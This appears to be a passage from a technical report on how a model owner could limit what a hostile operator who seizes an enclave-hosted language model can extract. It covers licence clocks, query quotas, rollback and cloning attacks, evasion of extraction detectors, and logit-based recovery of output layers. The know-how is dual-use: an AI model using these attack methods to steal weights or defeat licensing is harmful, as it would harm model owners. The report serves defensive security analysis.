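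The operator gains nothing by delaying this message if the serving code measures how long the reply took and adds the whole delay to the signed time. The licence might then end a little early, but not late. Pausing the enclave doesn't help either, because the counter keeps running. The operator cannot forge the signed time, and the random number prevents it from reusing an old one. It also cannot edit the expiry date without changing the image or breaking the encryption on the key message.

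An ordinary network outage doesn't interrupt service for honest customers before the expiry date, unless they have to restart. After a restart at a disconnected site, the serving code has no trustworthy date and should refuse to answer.

The drawback is that an operator that seizes a site two months into a one-year licence can query the model for another ten months. On the hardware in the earlier gateway example, which generates 5,000 tokens a second, that would be about 130 billion tokens.

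### Signed renewal with a random number

A model owner can shorten this exposure by issuing short licences and renewing them often. For each renewal, the serving code generates a random number inside the enclave, records the protected counter's reading, and sends the number to the owner with a fresh attestation. If the owner still trusts the site, the owner's server signs a message containing the number and the length of the next licence period. The serving code verifies the signature with a public key in the measured image and checks that the number matches the one it sent.

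The operator cannot produce this signature, because the owner holds the private key. It cannot replay last week's approval either, because that one contains a different number. If it blocks the reply, the licence runs out at the end of the current period.

An operator can gain from holding a reply if the serving code starts the new period when the reply arrives. The operator could obtain a genuine approval before the owner learned of the takeover, keep it until the current period was almost over, and then deliver it. The owner can prevent this by starting each period when the enclave sent its random number, so that any delay uses up part of the new period. Pausing the enclave also uses up licensed time, provided that the code uses a protected counter.

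A quiet takeover is harder to deal with, because an operator who passes along every renewal message unchanged can keep the oracle running for as long as the owner keeps signing. A fresh attestation would not reveal the change of control. The owner could require each renewal request to include a count, which the operator could not alter, of the tokens served since the previous request. A sudden rise would be a warning, though a patient operator could keep its queries near the customer's usual level.

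If an outage prevents an honest customer from renewing their licence before the current period ends, their service stops. A longer period protects customers from longer outages, but it gives a captor the same extra time.

### A limit on work between renewals

The owner can avoid relying on a clock by having each signed renewal permit a set number of tokens. The serving code subtracts every token it generates and stops at zero until another renewal arrives.

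T3E, an earlier trusted-time system that Bettinger and colleagues discuss in the TriHaRd paper, applies a similar limit to time readings. It gets timestamps from a TPM and lets a program use each one only a limited number of times before waiting for another. An operator who delays the timestamps slows the program down, which its users may notice. Bettinger and colleagues point out that the right limit is hard to choose because it depends on the code, the hardware and the number of requests. A model owner would have a similar problem, since a token limit that allows for a customer's busiest day is very loose on a quiet one.

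A work limit lets the operator pause the enclave without losing any tokens. The operator could use half of them, pause for a month to train a student model on the answers, and use the rest on whatever the student did badly. The total number of tokens would be the same, but the operator could choose its prompts better. A time limit would remove this advantage.

If each approval added tokens to the balance, the operator could also use delayed messages to build up a large reserve before the owner noticed. The serving code should therefore replace the old balance with the new one and accept a reply only to its latest request. The operator cannot forge an approval or change the balance in the enclave's memory, but it could roll back a balance that the enclave saves to disk.

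In an outage, a work limit is hardest on the heaviest users. One approval might last a week in an office that rarely uses the model but run out by the afternoon in a busy one.

### An example with a 24-hour period

Suppose each approval lasts 24 hours from when the enclave sends its request, and the serving code requests a new one every six hours. The hardware again generates 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour. The enclave sends a request at 06:00 on Monday and receives approval. At 09:00 a hostile operator takes over and disconnects the site.

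The licence ends at 06:00 on Tuesday, so the operator has 21 hours and can collect up to 378 million tokens. It would have had 24 hours and up to 432 million tokens if it had taken over just after a renewal, or 18 hours and up to 324 million if it had taken over just before one.

A cleverer operator leaves the connection alone so that the licence keeps renewing. If the owner learns of the takeover at 17:00 and stops signing renewals, the licence renewed at noon still lasts until noon on Tuesday, which gives the operator 27 hours in total. Each further day before the owner finds out would give the operator another 432 million tokens.

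How much this operator collects also depends on the clock and the renewal rules:

| Licence check | Last answer | Tokens after the takeover, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Protected counter; period starts when the enclave sends its request | Tuesday 12:00 | 486 million |
| Protected counter; period starts when the reply arrives, and the operator holds the noon reply until 06:00 on Tuesday | Wednesday 06:00 | 810 million |
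| TPM clock running 32.5% slow from noon on Monday | Tuesday 23:33 | 694 million |
| Host-supplied clock that the operator keeps setting back | When the power fails | 432 million a day, without limit |
| Protected counter, plus a limit of 60 million tokens per approval | Monday 15:20 | 114 million |

Errors in the protected counters are far smaller. *x86/sev* (2025), a Linux patch to the code for AMD's Secure TSC, reports that the frequency given to guests was typically about 0.2% off, and corrects the error. Without the correction, a 24-hour period would be about three minutes too long or too short, which is enough time for less than a million tokens.

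Now suppose there is no takeover, but a builder cuts the site's cable at 09:00 on Monday and the repair takes 48 hours. The model stops at 06:00 on Tuesday, leaving customers without it for 27 hours. A 72-hour period would keep the model running throughout the repair, but it would also let a captor collect up to 1.3 billion tokens after the last approval.

### Stopping or continuing when renewal fails

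The serving code cannot tell the builder from the hostile operator, because no reply arrives in either case. If the code keeps running without approval to spare honest customers, an operator can defeat the licence by unplugging a cable.

SecureLease's server gives larger leases to machines with poor connections, as long as they rarely crash, so that they can work offline for longer. In the tested configuration, a machine normally receives a quarter of its full share. If its network reliability score falls to 0.25, the formula raises the lease to the full share, before other adjustments. This is sensible for ordinary software, but a captor could lower the machine's score by dropping messages and so quadruple the lease. A model owner would do better to fix the lease period in advance, regardless of network conditions.

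The owner could also slow the model down after a missed renewal instead of stopping it at once. At 5% of full speed, the example hardware would produce 21.6 million tokens a day, which might be enough for a customer's urgent work. A captor would get tokens at the same rate, about 151 million over a week, so the slower service would still need a fixed cutoff.

The owner's signing service can also fail, and if it is down for longer than the renewal period, the model stops at every customer's site. This would make the service an attractive target for anyone who wanted to shut the model down. The owner can run several signing servers in different places, but if each holds a copy of the private key, there are more copies to steal. An operator with a stolen copy could approve its own renewals indefinitely.

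Frequent renewal is impractical at an air-gapped site because someone would have to carry each request out and bring the signed reply back. The owner would therefore probably choose a licence period of weeks. On the example hardware, a 30-day period would allow a captor up to 13 billion tokens.

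## Query quotas counted inside the enclave: MLCapsule and counter resets

A 30-day licence lets a captor query the model any number of times before it expires, whereas a query quota limits how much the model answers. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early quota of this kind. Its design would let customers run a provider's machine-learning model in an enclave on their own computers, so their data would never leave their machines. The provider would keep its weights secret and still charge by the query. At the time, Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries for its image-recognition service, and a customer with an ordinary copy of such a model could have used it for free.

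### How MLCapsule works

During setup, the customer downloads the enclave program, which it can inspect, and starts it on a processor with Intel's SGX. The enclave attests to the provider, which sends it the encrypted weights. The enclave then seals the weights by encrypting them with a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive. The customer keeps the sealed file on its own disk and never has to contact the provider again.

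To run a query, an ordinary program on the customer's machine restores the enclave and gives it the sealed file and the input. The enclave unseals the weights, computes the answer and returns it. The provider sets a query limit during setup, and the enclave adds one to a counter for every answer. Once the counter passes the limit, the enclave returns an error.

Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a variant for customers who would rather buy queries one at a time than in blocks. The customer sends the provider a hash of each query, and the provider signs the hash without seeing the query itself. The enclave answers only if the signature matches the query.

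Hanzlik and colleagues prove that MLCapsule is only an inference oracle, meaning that a customer with the enclave learns no more about the weights than one who queries the same model over the internet. Their proof puts no limit on what the answers reveal, and they say any such limit would have to rest on empirical data.

The MLCapsule prototype ran two image-recognition networks on a desktop processor. VGG-16 took 1,145 milliseconds per image in the enclave and 736 outside it, and MobileNet took 427 inside and 197 outside. Some single layers ran almost 25 times slower in the enclave. SGX's small memory was one difficulty, as it was for SecureLease. Unsealing one large layer in 2 MB pieces cut that layer's time from a second to about a tenth of a second. The slowdown would be far smaller today, given what NVIDIA measured on its own chips, and the counter itself adds almost no overhead.

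### Defences against model stealing

MLCapsule can also run defences inside the enclave, where the customer can't switch them off. One is a small classifier that looks for inputs crafted to reveal a network's design, such as its filter sizes. Hanzlik and colleagues trained it on 4,500 crafted images and 4,500 ordinary handwritten digits. It classified all 1,000 new images correctly and added less than a millisecond to each query. They warn that the attack they tested wasn't designed to avoid detection. Another defence adds noise to the model's confidence scores to hide which examples the model was trained on.

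To detect model stealing, MLCapsule used PRADA, a detector that other researchers had just published. PRADA stores a selection of past queries and measures how far each new query is from them. Ordinary queries add to the stored set at a steady rate, but the artificial queries in known attacks mostly don't, so a change in the rate reveals the attack. With 3,000 stored images, the check took 35 milliseconds per query for small handwritten digits and 2.2 seconds for larger pictures of traffic signs.

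Hanzlik and colleagues thought detection would work better in MLCapsule than in an ordinary online service. Each enclave belongs to a known customer and a new one takes some effort to set up, so the provider could identify a thief and expel or prosecute them. Expulsion is unlikely to deter a hostile operator that has seized a building.

### How a stored count goes backwards

MLCapsule's counter is vulnerable to rollback, as Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge. The sealed file that holds the count is on the customer's disk. The customer can't read or edit it, but can copy it on the first day, use up the quota, and give the enclave the old copy. The old file is genuine, so the enclave accepts it and restarts the count.

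*MammothDP* (2026) describes the same attack on a privacy budget. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding noise to each result and limiting how much all the results together may reveal. This limit is the privacy budget, and an enclave can enforce it by subtracting from the budget before each release and sealing the remainder. An operator who gives the enclave an earlier sealed value can use the same budget twice.

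*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) states that an enclave's protection applies only while the program runs. Newer confidential virtual machines have the same problem. *Rollbaccine* (2025) warns that developers move unmodified applications into them believing that the hardware protects integrity, but the hardware doesn't stop anyone from restoring the disk to an earlier state.

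SGX also allows an operator to start several copies of an enclave program from the same files on the same machine. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, distinguish this from copying a running enclave with its memory, which SGX is designed to prevent. The copies can all open the same sealed data, so if that data includes a balance of 50 million tokens, ten copies could spend 500 million between them. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX designs and found 14 vulnerable to copying, including three that already had counters that protected them from rollback.

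### Remedies and what they trust

A hardware monotonic counter is a number in permanent memory that can only go up. Whenever the enclave saves its state, it increases the counter and writes the new value into the saved file. After a restart, the enclave rejects any file whose value doesn't match the counter.

In *ROTE* (2017), Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues measured the counters that Intel then offered with SGX. Each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes, so an enclave that updated its counter four times a second would wear out the memory in a few days. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing the machine's battery deleted every counter. Intel has since withdrawn the service along with its trusted clock, and Briongos and colleagues say that SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud.

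A query quota needs few counter writes if the serving code reserves tokens in blocks. The code could increase the counter once and record a million tokens as spent before serving them. A quota of 200 million tokens would then need 200 writes, and a crash would waste at most one block. This also deals with copies if the serving code checks the counter at every reservation, not only at startup. After one copy reserves a block, the counter no longer matches the value held by the other copies, so they should stop.

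Matetic and colleagues avoid the hardware counter by having enclaves on several machines store one another's counts. An enclave that restarts retrieves the latest value from the others. On a local network, an update took only one or two milliseconds. Surviving *f* broken processors and *u* unreachable ones requires *f* + 2*u* + 1 machines. Someone who wants to turn back a count has to reset the whole group, which is difficult when different parties own the machines, but after a seizure the captor may own all of them.

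*Rollbaccine* applies the same idea to the disk by copying an application's writes to other machines, so the application needs no changes. Keshavarzi and colleagues have an algorithm that can recover even if every machine rolls back at some point, as long as rollbacks don't happen too often. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) relies on the enclave's clients, who together keep a record of what the enclave has done and can detect if it is rolled back.

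| Remedy | What it trusts | If a captor holds the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | The chip that stores the number | Works, if the serving code refuses to start when the counter is missing |
| Counts held by other enclaves | That nobody resets the whole group | Fails, unless enough of the group is elsewhere |
| Disk writes copied to other machines | The machines that hold the copies | Fails, unless enough of the copies are elsewhere |
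| Clients that remember past answers | The clients | Fails, because the captor is every client |
| A count on the model owner's server | The owner and the connection to it | Works, but the model stops when the connection does |

### A count held only in memory

A model owner may not need any of these remedies, though this is an inference from how enclaves work, and none of the papers above makes it.

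If the serving code keeps its query count only in the enclave's protected memory, the operator can't edit the count or replace it with an older one while the enclave is running. Restarting the enclave resets the count but also clears the model from memory. Loading the model again requires another key release, which the operator can't get if the key server is outside the site and the owner has stopped approving requests.

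A quota on total tokens therefore needs neither a trusted clock nor permanent storage. Pausing the enclave for a month doesn't change the number of tokens left, and there is no file to roll back. The enclave has to count tokens rather than queries because a language model's answer can be one word or thousands. If the serving code also returns log-probabilities for the prompt, it has to count prompt tokens too. Otherwise the captor could have the model score long documents while using almost none of the quota.

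The argument fails if the site can restart the model by itself. MLCapsule needs rollback protection because it seals the weights on the customer's disk so that the customer can work offline. NVIDIA's version for virtual machines has its key manager on the customer's premises, so every restart there would reload the model and reset the quota.

Copies made before the seizure are harder to guard against. Old disks hold only encrypted weights, and a recording of an earlier key release is useless without that enclave's temporary key. But an operator who planned ahead, or an employee working for it, could have started extra enclaves while the owner was still approving requests. Each would have its own key and its own full quota. Keeping nothing on disk doesn't solve this. Seven of the 14 vulnerable designs that Briongos and colleagues found stored no state. The owner can solve it by deducting each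 new enclave's entire quota from the site's total before sending the key, and refusing requests once the total runs out.

The serving code also must not pass the key to other enclaves, even though that would make it easier to add more at busy times. If each enclave could pass the key to a new one with a fresh quota, the captor could keep querying the model indefinitely. Some confidential virtual machines can move between hosts while running, so the owner would have to disable this feature or ensure that the original stops when the copy starts.

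All this would cause honest customers to lose tokens. After a power failure, the enclave has no record of how much of its quota remained, and the owner can't simply trust the customer's figure. The enclave could send the owner signed usage reports, but a dishonest customer could withhold the latest ones before cutting the power. The safe rule is to treat the whole quota as used, which is a good reason to issue it in small amounts.

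### An example with 100 enclaves

An operator who seizes the enclaves can use whatever quota the customers have left. Suppose a site has 100 enclaves, each with the hardware from the earlier examples and generating 5,000 tokens a second. The model's owner gave each enclave 200 million tokens for the month, and each has 50 million left when a hostile operator takes over. The operator can collect 100 × 50 million = 5 billion tokens. At full speed this takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, after which the model stops for good.

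| Situation | Tokens the captor can collect, at most |
|---|---|
| Count in memory, key server elsewhere | 5 billion |
| The same, with 20 unused enclaves that an accomplice started beforehand | 9 billion |
| The same as the first row, but the takeover comes on the first day of the month | 20 billion |
| The owner issues tokens 10 million at a time | 1 billion |
| Key server on site, and a new quota at every restart | 43 billion a day, without limit |

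For comparison, the captor in the 24-hour licence example had 21 hours left. With 100 enclaves it could have collected 37.8 billion tokens.

Issuing 10 million tokens at a time gives the captor the least to use, but the enclaves then have to contact the owner often. Each new block should follow the same rules as a licence renewal, so that the captor can't save up approvals. An enclave at full speed uses 10 million tokens in 33 minutes. An enclave serving the 300-employee company in the gateway example, which uses 60 million tokens a day, could run for about four hours if a broken cable cut it off from the owner. At an air-gapped site, the quota would have to last until the next courier arrived.

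### Request tokens signed outside the site

An owner can also issue permission one request at a time, as in a system used by millions of iPhones and Macs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that run the company's larger models for requests a device can't handle alone. Each request carries a single-use credential.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) traces how a device gets a request answered. The device first proves to Apple's identity service that it is eligible and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this token at a separate service for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. A gateway checks the one-time token and passes the encrypted request to a server, which decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token and answers.

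Apple uses blind signatures for these tokens. The device scrambles a token before sending it, Apple signs the scrambled version, and the device unscrambles it without invalidating the signature. Apple can later confirm that it signed the token but can't tell which device the token was signed for.

The service enforces the quota by limiting how many one-time tokens a device can get. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, found that a device keeps about 50 of these tokens, which expire after roughly 12 hours. Heavy users reached a limit at several million tokens of text a day, then had to wait about a day for the service to issue more one-time tokens.

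Because the signing service is somewhere else, a captor who seized the site could not sign new one-time tokens and would have only the unspent ones already there. If 300 users each had 50 unspent one-time tokens, and the serving code capped each answer at 4,000 tokens of text, the captor could get 60 million tokens of text. Without that cap, the one-time tokens would limit the number of requests but do little to limit how much text each one returned.

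However, Apple's gateway, like the one in NVIDIA's design, is outside the hardware-protected boundary, so someone who seized the building could replace it with one that approved every request. Dittmar and colleagues also found that Apple's gateway sometimes accepted the same one-time token more than once, and that the servers didn't verify the signature on the long-lived token. They reported this to Apple, which clarified its documentation but didn't change the checks. That may be reasonable for Apple, which runs the gateway itself and mainly wants to protect its users' privacy, but a model owner that feared a seizure would have to put the check in the serving code.

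The serving code would then need a list of the tokens it had already accepted, which it could keep in memory for the same reasons as the quota. But 100 enclaves with separate lists would each accept the same token once, so every token should specify which enclave may accept it.

For language models, the signature on an MLCapsule query should cover a serial number as well as the prompt. Hanzlik and colleagues chose a hash so that a customer couldn't use one signature for two different queries, but the customer can still send the same query again. This is harmless with an image classifier because the answer is the same each time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a captor could send one signed prompt a thousand times and collect a thousand different answers.

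In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of its models would run on Google Cloud, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices send data only to programs it has approved. This protects users from a dishonest host, but it doesn't determine who may query the model.

### When one party sends every query

Moving a per-user limit from the gateway into the enclave would not help much, because a captor could still act as every user.

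*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) argues that single queries in an extraction attack often look harmless, so a defender should compare whole batches. Its detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, then measures how far a batch of 1,500 queries differs from past traffic from honest users. It caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker, 93.7% of those in which the attacker sent a tenth of the queries, and 59% of those in which the attacker sent a twentieth. It raised a false alarm on 0.3% of batches from honest users. An adapted version of PRADA caught only 77.8% of the batches that came entirely from an attacker.

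On these figures, a captor that sent only extraction queries would be easier to catch than a thief hiding among honest customers. But the attacks in the test drew on narrow sources such as medical questions and Wikipedia text, and the captor can choose its queries to evade the detector. The serving code isn't secret, so the captor can build its own copy of the detector and test prompts on it first. It may also have a good sample of honest prompts, because it has captured the customer's computers, where people wrote them. It could resend those prompts or have another model write thousands more like them.

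Attackers used to need many extra queries to disguise their copying. *PRADA* (2018) reports that one attacker who needed 6,680 useful queries had to add 41,160 dummy queries to avoid detection, so only 14% of its queries were useful. Attackers also had easier ways around the detector. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA did not detect those who used natural images instead of artificial ones. With a language model, the disguise may take no extra queries, because a captor that wants a general copy can train it on the answers to ordinary office questions, which the detector has to allow.

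The enclave also has to act on an alarm by itself, since the captor would be unlikely to forward it to the owner. At 500 tokens an answer, the example hardware handles 864,000 queries a day, or 576 batches of 1,500. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per batch, an enclave that shut down at the first alarm would cut off honest customers nearly twice a day. If it waited for several alarms in a row, the captor would get more answers before the shutdown. A detector that learned from recent traffic would cause fewer false alarms as customers' habits changed, but a captor could change its queries gradually until the detector treated them as normal.

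## Recovering weights from answers: the 2024 attack on production models

Quotas and licences limit how many answers a captor can collect, and those limits would matter far more if enough answers could reveal the model's weights. As of early December 2026, no published method recovers a whole large language model this way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues came closest for commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), where they extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's public interface.

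### Many scores from a few numbers

To predict the next token, a language model first converts the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a large table of weights, the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit:

*z* = *W* × *h*

Here *h* is the hidden vector, whose length *d* is the hidden size, and *z* is the list of logits, one for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. The output matrix *W* has *V* rows and *d* columns. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, whose logarithms are the log-probabilities.

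The attack works because *V* is much larger than *d*. In the open model LLaMA 65B, 32,000 logits depend on a hidden vector of only 8,192 numbers.

In a toy model, the vocabulary has five tokens and the hidden size is two. The rows of the secret output matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). An attacker sends three prompts, whose hidden vectors are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The attacker can't see these vectors either, only the logits:

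| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Token 4 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| Token 5 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

Column C is twice column A minus column B. Every further prompt would also give a combination of A and B, so the attacker learns that the hidden size is two. In a real model, the number of independent columns (the rank) stops growing once it reaches the hidden size, *d*.

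Columns A and B also reveal the output matrix *W*, but only up to a linear transformation. Together they equal *W* × *G*, where *G* is a two-by-two matrix made of the first two hidden vectors, which the attacker doesn't know. Even so, the attacker can now predict logits it hasn't seen. If a fourth prompt gives the first two tokens logits of 5 and 5, the only combination that fits is twice A plus B, so the other three logits must be 10, 5 and 0.

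Because of rounding errors in a real model, no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop in that variation. With the open model Pythia 1.4B, the number of significant directions grew with every query up to 2,048, the model's hidden size, and then stopped growing.

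### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested the attack on six open models, where they could check the results. They found the hidden size to within one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the attack counted 757 dimensions instead of 768 because 11 were too faint to detect at normal precision. With the best choice of *G*, the recovered output matrices had errors at least 30 times smaller than those of a randomly initialised matrix.

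Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a chosen value, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens, so that developers could encourage or suppress particular words. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. Subtracting the bias gave each token's logit relative to the reference. At four logits per query, one complete column for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries, though they found ways to get several columns from a single query.

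| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the tests and confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct. To protect the weights, Carlini and colleagues didn't extract the output matrices of the last three models, and they deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096, with queries that cost less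 than $1,000.

The output matrix is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered matrix, except that the hidden size gives some indication of the model's overall size.

### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper suggests is refusing requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, because having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models through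 workarounds.

Hiding log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if users can still set a logit bias. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the top token's. The best version of this method in the 2024 paper needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) extracted more information from the chosen tokens than earlier attacks had. Those attacks found only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the exact bias at which the model switches tokens also depends on the logits' absolute size. Chen and Gong recovered exact logits from a small Qwen model running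 on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three open-source serving programs, with an average of about 120 queries per prompt. They also recovered the whole output matrix of a model with 260,000 weights, again up to a linear transformation.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

The last layer is a single matrix multiplication, so its outputs are always combinations of a few fixed columns. The earlier layers have non-linear functions between them, which break this pattern. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending the attack to them.

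The unknown matrix *G* is not the main obstacle to copying the model. Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can determine a transformer's output matrix exactly, because rotating all the hidden vectors and adjusting the other layers' weights to match produces a model that gives identical answers. But a thief who could recover the rest of the model in any of these equivalent forms would have a working copy.

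In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues tested an attack that recovers slightly more. Just before the output matrix, most language models scale the hidden vector to a standard length, which puts all these vectors on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who finds the ellipse learns the stretch, the rotation, and a set of constants called the bias. The attack worked on a model with a million weights and a hidden size of 64.

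For a 70-billion-weight model with a hidden size of 8,192, the attack would need 33.6 million lists of logits. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost at over $16 million, assuming that queries are priced about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. A captor wouldn't have to pay that. The hardware in the earlier examples generates 33.6 million tokens in under two hours, so it could supply the lists if the serving code returned enough log-probabilities with each token. The captor would then have to fit the ellipse, which takes time that grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. Extrapolating roughly from runs on 64 processors, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the fit would take thousands of years, and it would recover only the last layer.

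### Exact recovery of small networks

Researchers can recover an entire network if it is small and simple enough. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. The network's output bends wherever a unit switches on or off, and an attacker who locates enough of these bends can calculate the weights layer by layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) reviews earlier attacks, and the largest network it mentions there had 1.2 million weights. A frontier model with a trillion weights is more than 800,000 times larger.

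Recovery is harder when the attacker sees only the network's final choice, such as "cat" or "dog". In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) managed it for trained image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) had found that depth is a serious problem for this approach, because some units almost never switch off and catching them when they do becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up another slow step by several orders of magnitude, but its test cases are still small, including LeNet-5, an image classifier from the 1990s.

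The first results for parts of transformers appeared in 2026. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proved that an attacker can exactly recover a single attention head, the component that combines information from different tokens. The attacker sends inputs of one or two vectors and solves the resulting equations, using a number of queries proportional to *d*², where *d* is the width. Real models run many heads side by side, and different sets of weights can then produce identical outputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) dealt with this by merging equivalent heads, and recovers *H* heads with 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries, or about 17 billion for 64 heads and a width of 8,192.

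A captor with a hundred enclaves might make billions of queries, but it wouldn't have the access these proofs assume. In the proofs, the attacker can enter any list of real numbers and get exact numerical answers from one attention layer or a one-layer transformer. A captor can enter only tokens, and each answer has passed through dozens of layers.

Shi and Fu came closer to real language models by working on feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights, taken from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. With high-precision arithmetic, their reconstructions had a median error below 1%, though the Llama test covered only part of the block's input. With the lower precision that deployed models commonly use, the error was below 5%, and no reconstruction matched every stored weight. Shi and Fu queried each block directly and describe getting the same information from a complete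 model's final outputs as "unsolved". Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, needed the same direct access to recover most of the weight directions in blocks from small image models.

An operator could also learn the model's behaviour without recovering its weights. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that the low-rank pattern extends approximately to whole sequences of tokens. They could generate a coherent reply to one prompt by combining the model's logits for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. An enclave that blocked certain prompts but returned log-probabilities for others might therefore leak some of the answers it was supposed to withhold.

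*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a follow-up by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, proves that an attacker with full log-probabilities could efficiently learn the behaviour of any model that fits the pattern closely enough. The open model they measured falls well short of what the proof requires. When they tried a simplified version on a story-writing model with 8 million weights, the copy's output included nonsense, such as a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

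### What the serving code returns

The serving code in a seized enclave determines whether the operator can use any of these methods. If the attested code returns only text and accepts no logit bias, the operator can't change this, because a modified program would fail attestation. The operator then couldn't get the logits that the 2024 attack requires.

The operator could still estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often each token comes first. Measuring the probability of a one-in-a-million token to within about 1% requires seeing that token about 10,000 times, which takes 10 billion samples. At 5,000 tokens a second, that is 23 days for one prompt. Recovering an output matrix with a hidden size of 8,192 takes at least 8,192 prompts, so the attack would take about 500 years, or five years with 100 enclaves. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted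 temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens, could also leak logits, so the serving code should limit those too.

OpenAI and Google could respond to the 2024 attack because they ran their own servers. The owner of a seized enclave can't update it, even if someone publishes a much better attack, so it is safer to build it without any feature that customers don't need. Chen and Gong's attack worked through the ordinary interfaces of three common serving programs, so an owner who packages one of them has to disable logit bias in the measured image.

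If the owner removes log-probabilities in a new image but a key server on the seized site still approves the old one, the operator could restart the enclave with the old image and get the log-probabilities back. The owner should withdraw approval of the old image as soon as customers have moved to the new one.

The serving code also has to keep the model's intermediate values inside the protected hardware. Hasan and Vassilev note that an attacker might get direct access to a block when a system splits a model across machines. Designs that run part of a model on an unprotected GPU could give the operator similar access. Nayan and colleagues guard against this by using single-use random numbers to mask the values that pass between the enclave and the GPU.

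A text-only interface deprives honest customers of some useful features, such as logit bias, which developers use to keep answers in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses and still block their attack. Returning log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens is a compromise that protects the model less. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), it limits the attacker's uncertainty to the probability shared among the hidden tokens. If the visible tokens account for 98% of the probability, only 2% is in doubt, and the captor can train a student model on the other 98%.

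## The distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini, 2024 to 2026

Most commercial interfaces no longer return log-probabilities, but distillation also works on plain text. US agencies and AI developers say that Chinese companies have been collecting answers from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini since at least late 2024 and training their own models on them. Those companies had to use services that the developers ran, monitored and could cut off. A captor would not face these constraints but would probably want much the same things from the model, so the campaigns are the best available guide to what it would collect.

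### The first count, in February 2026

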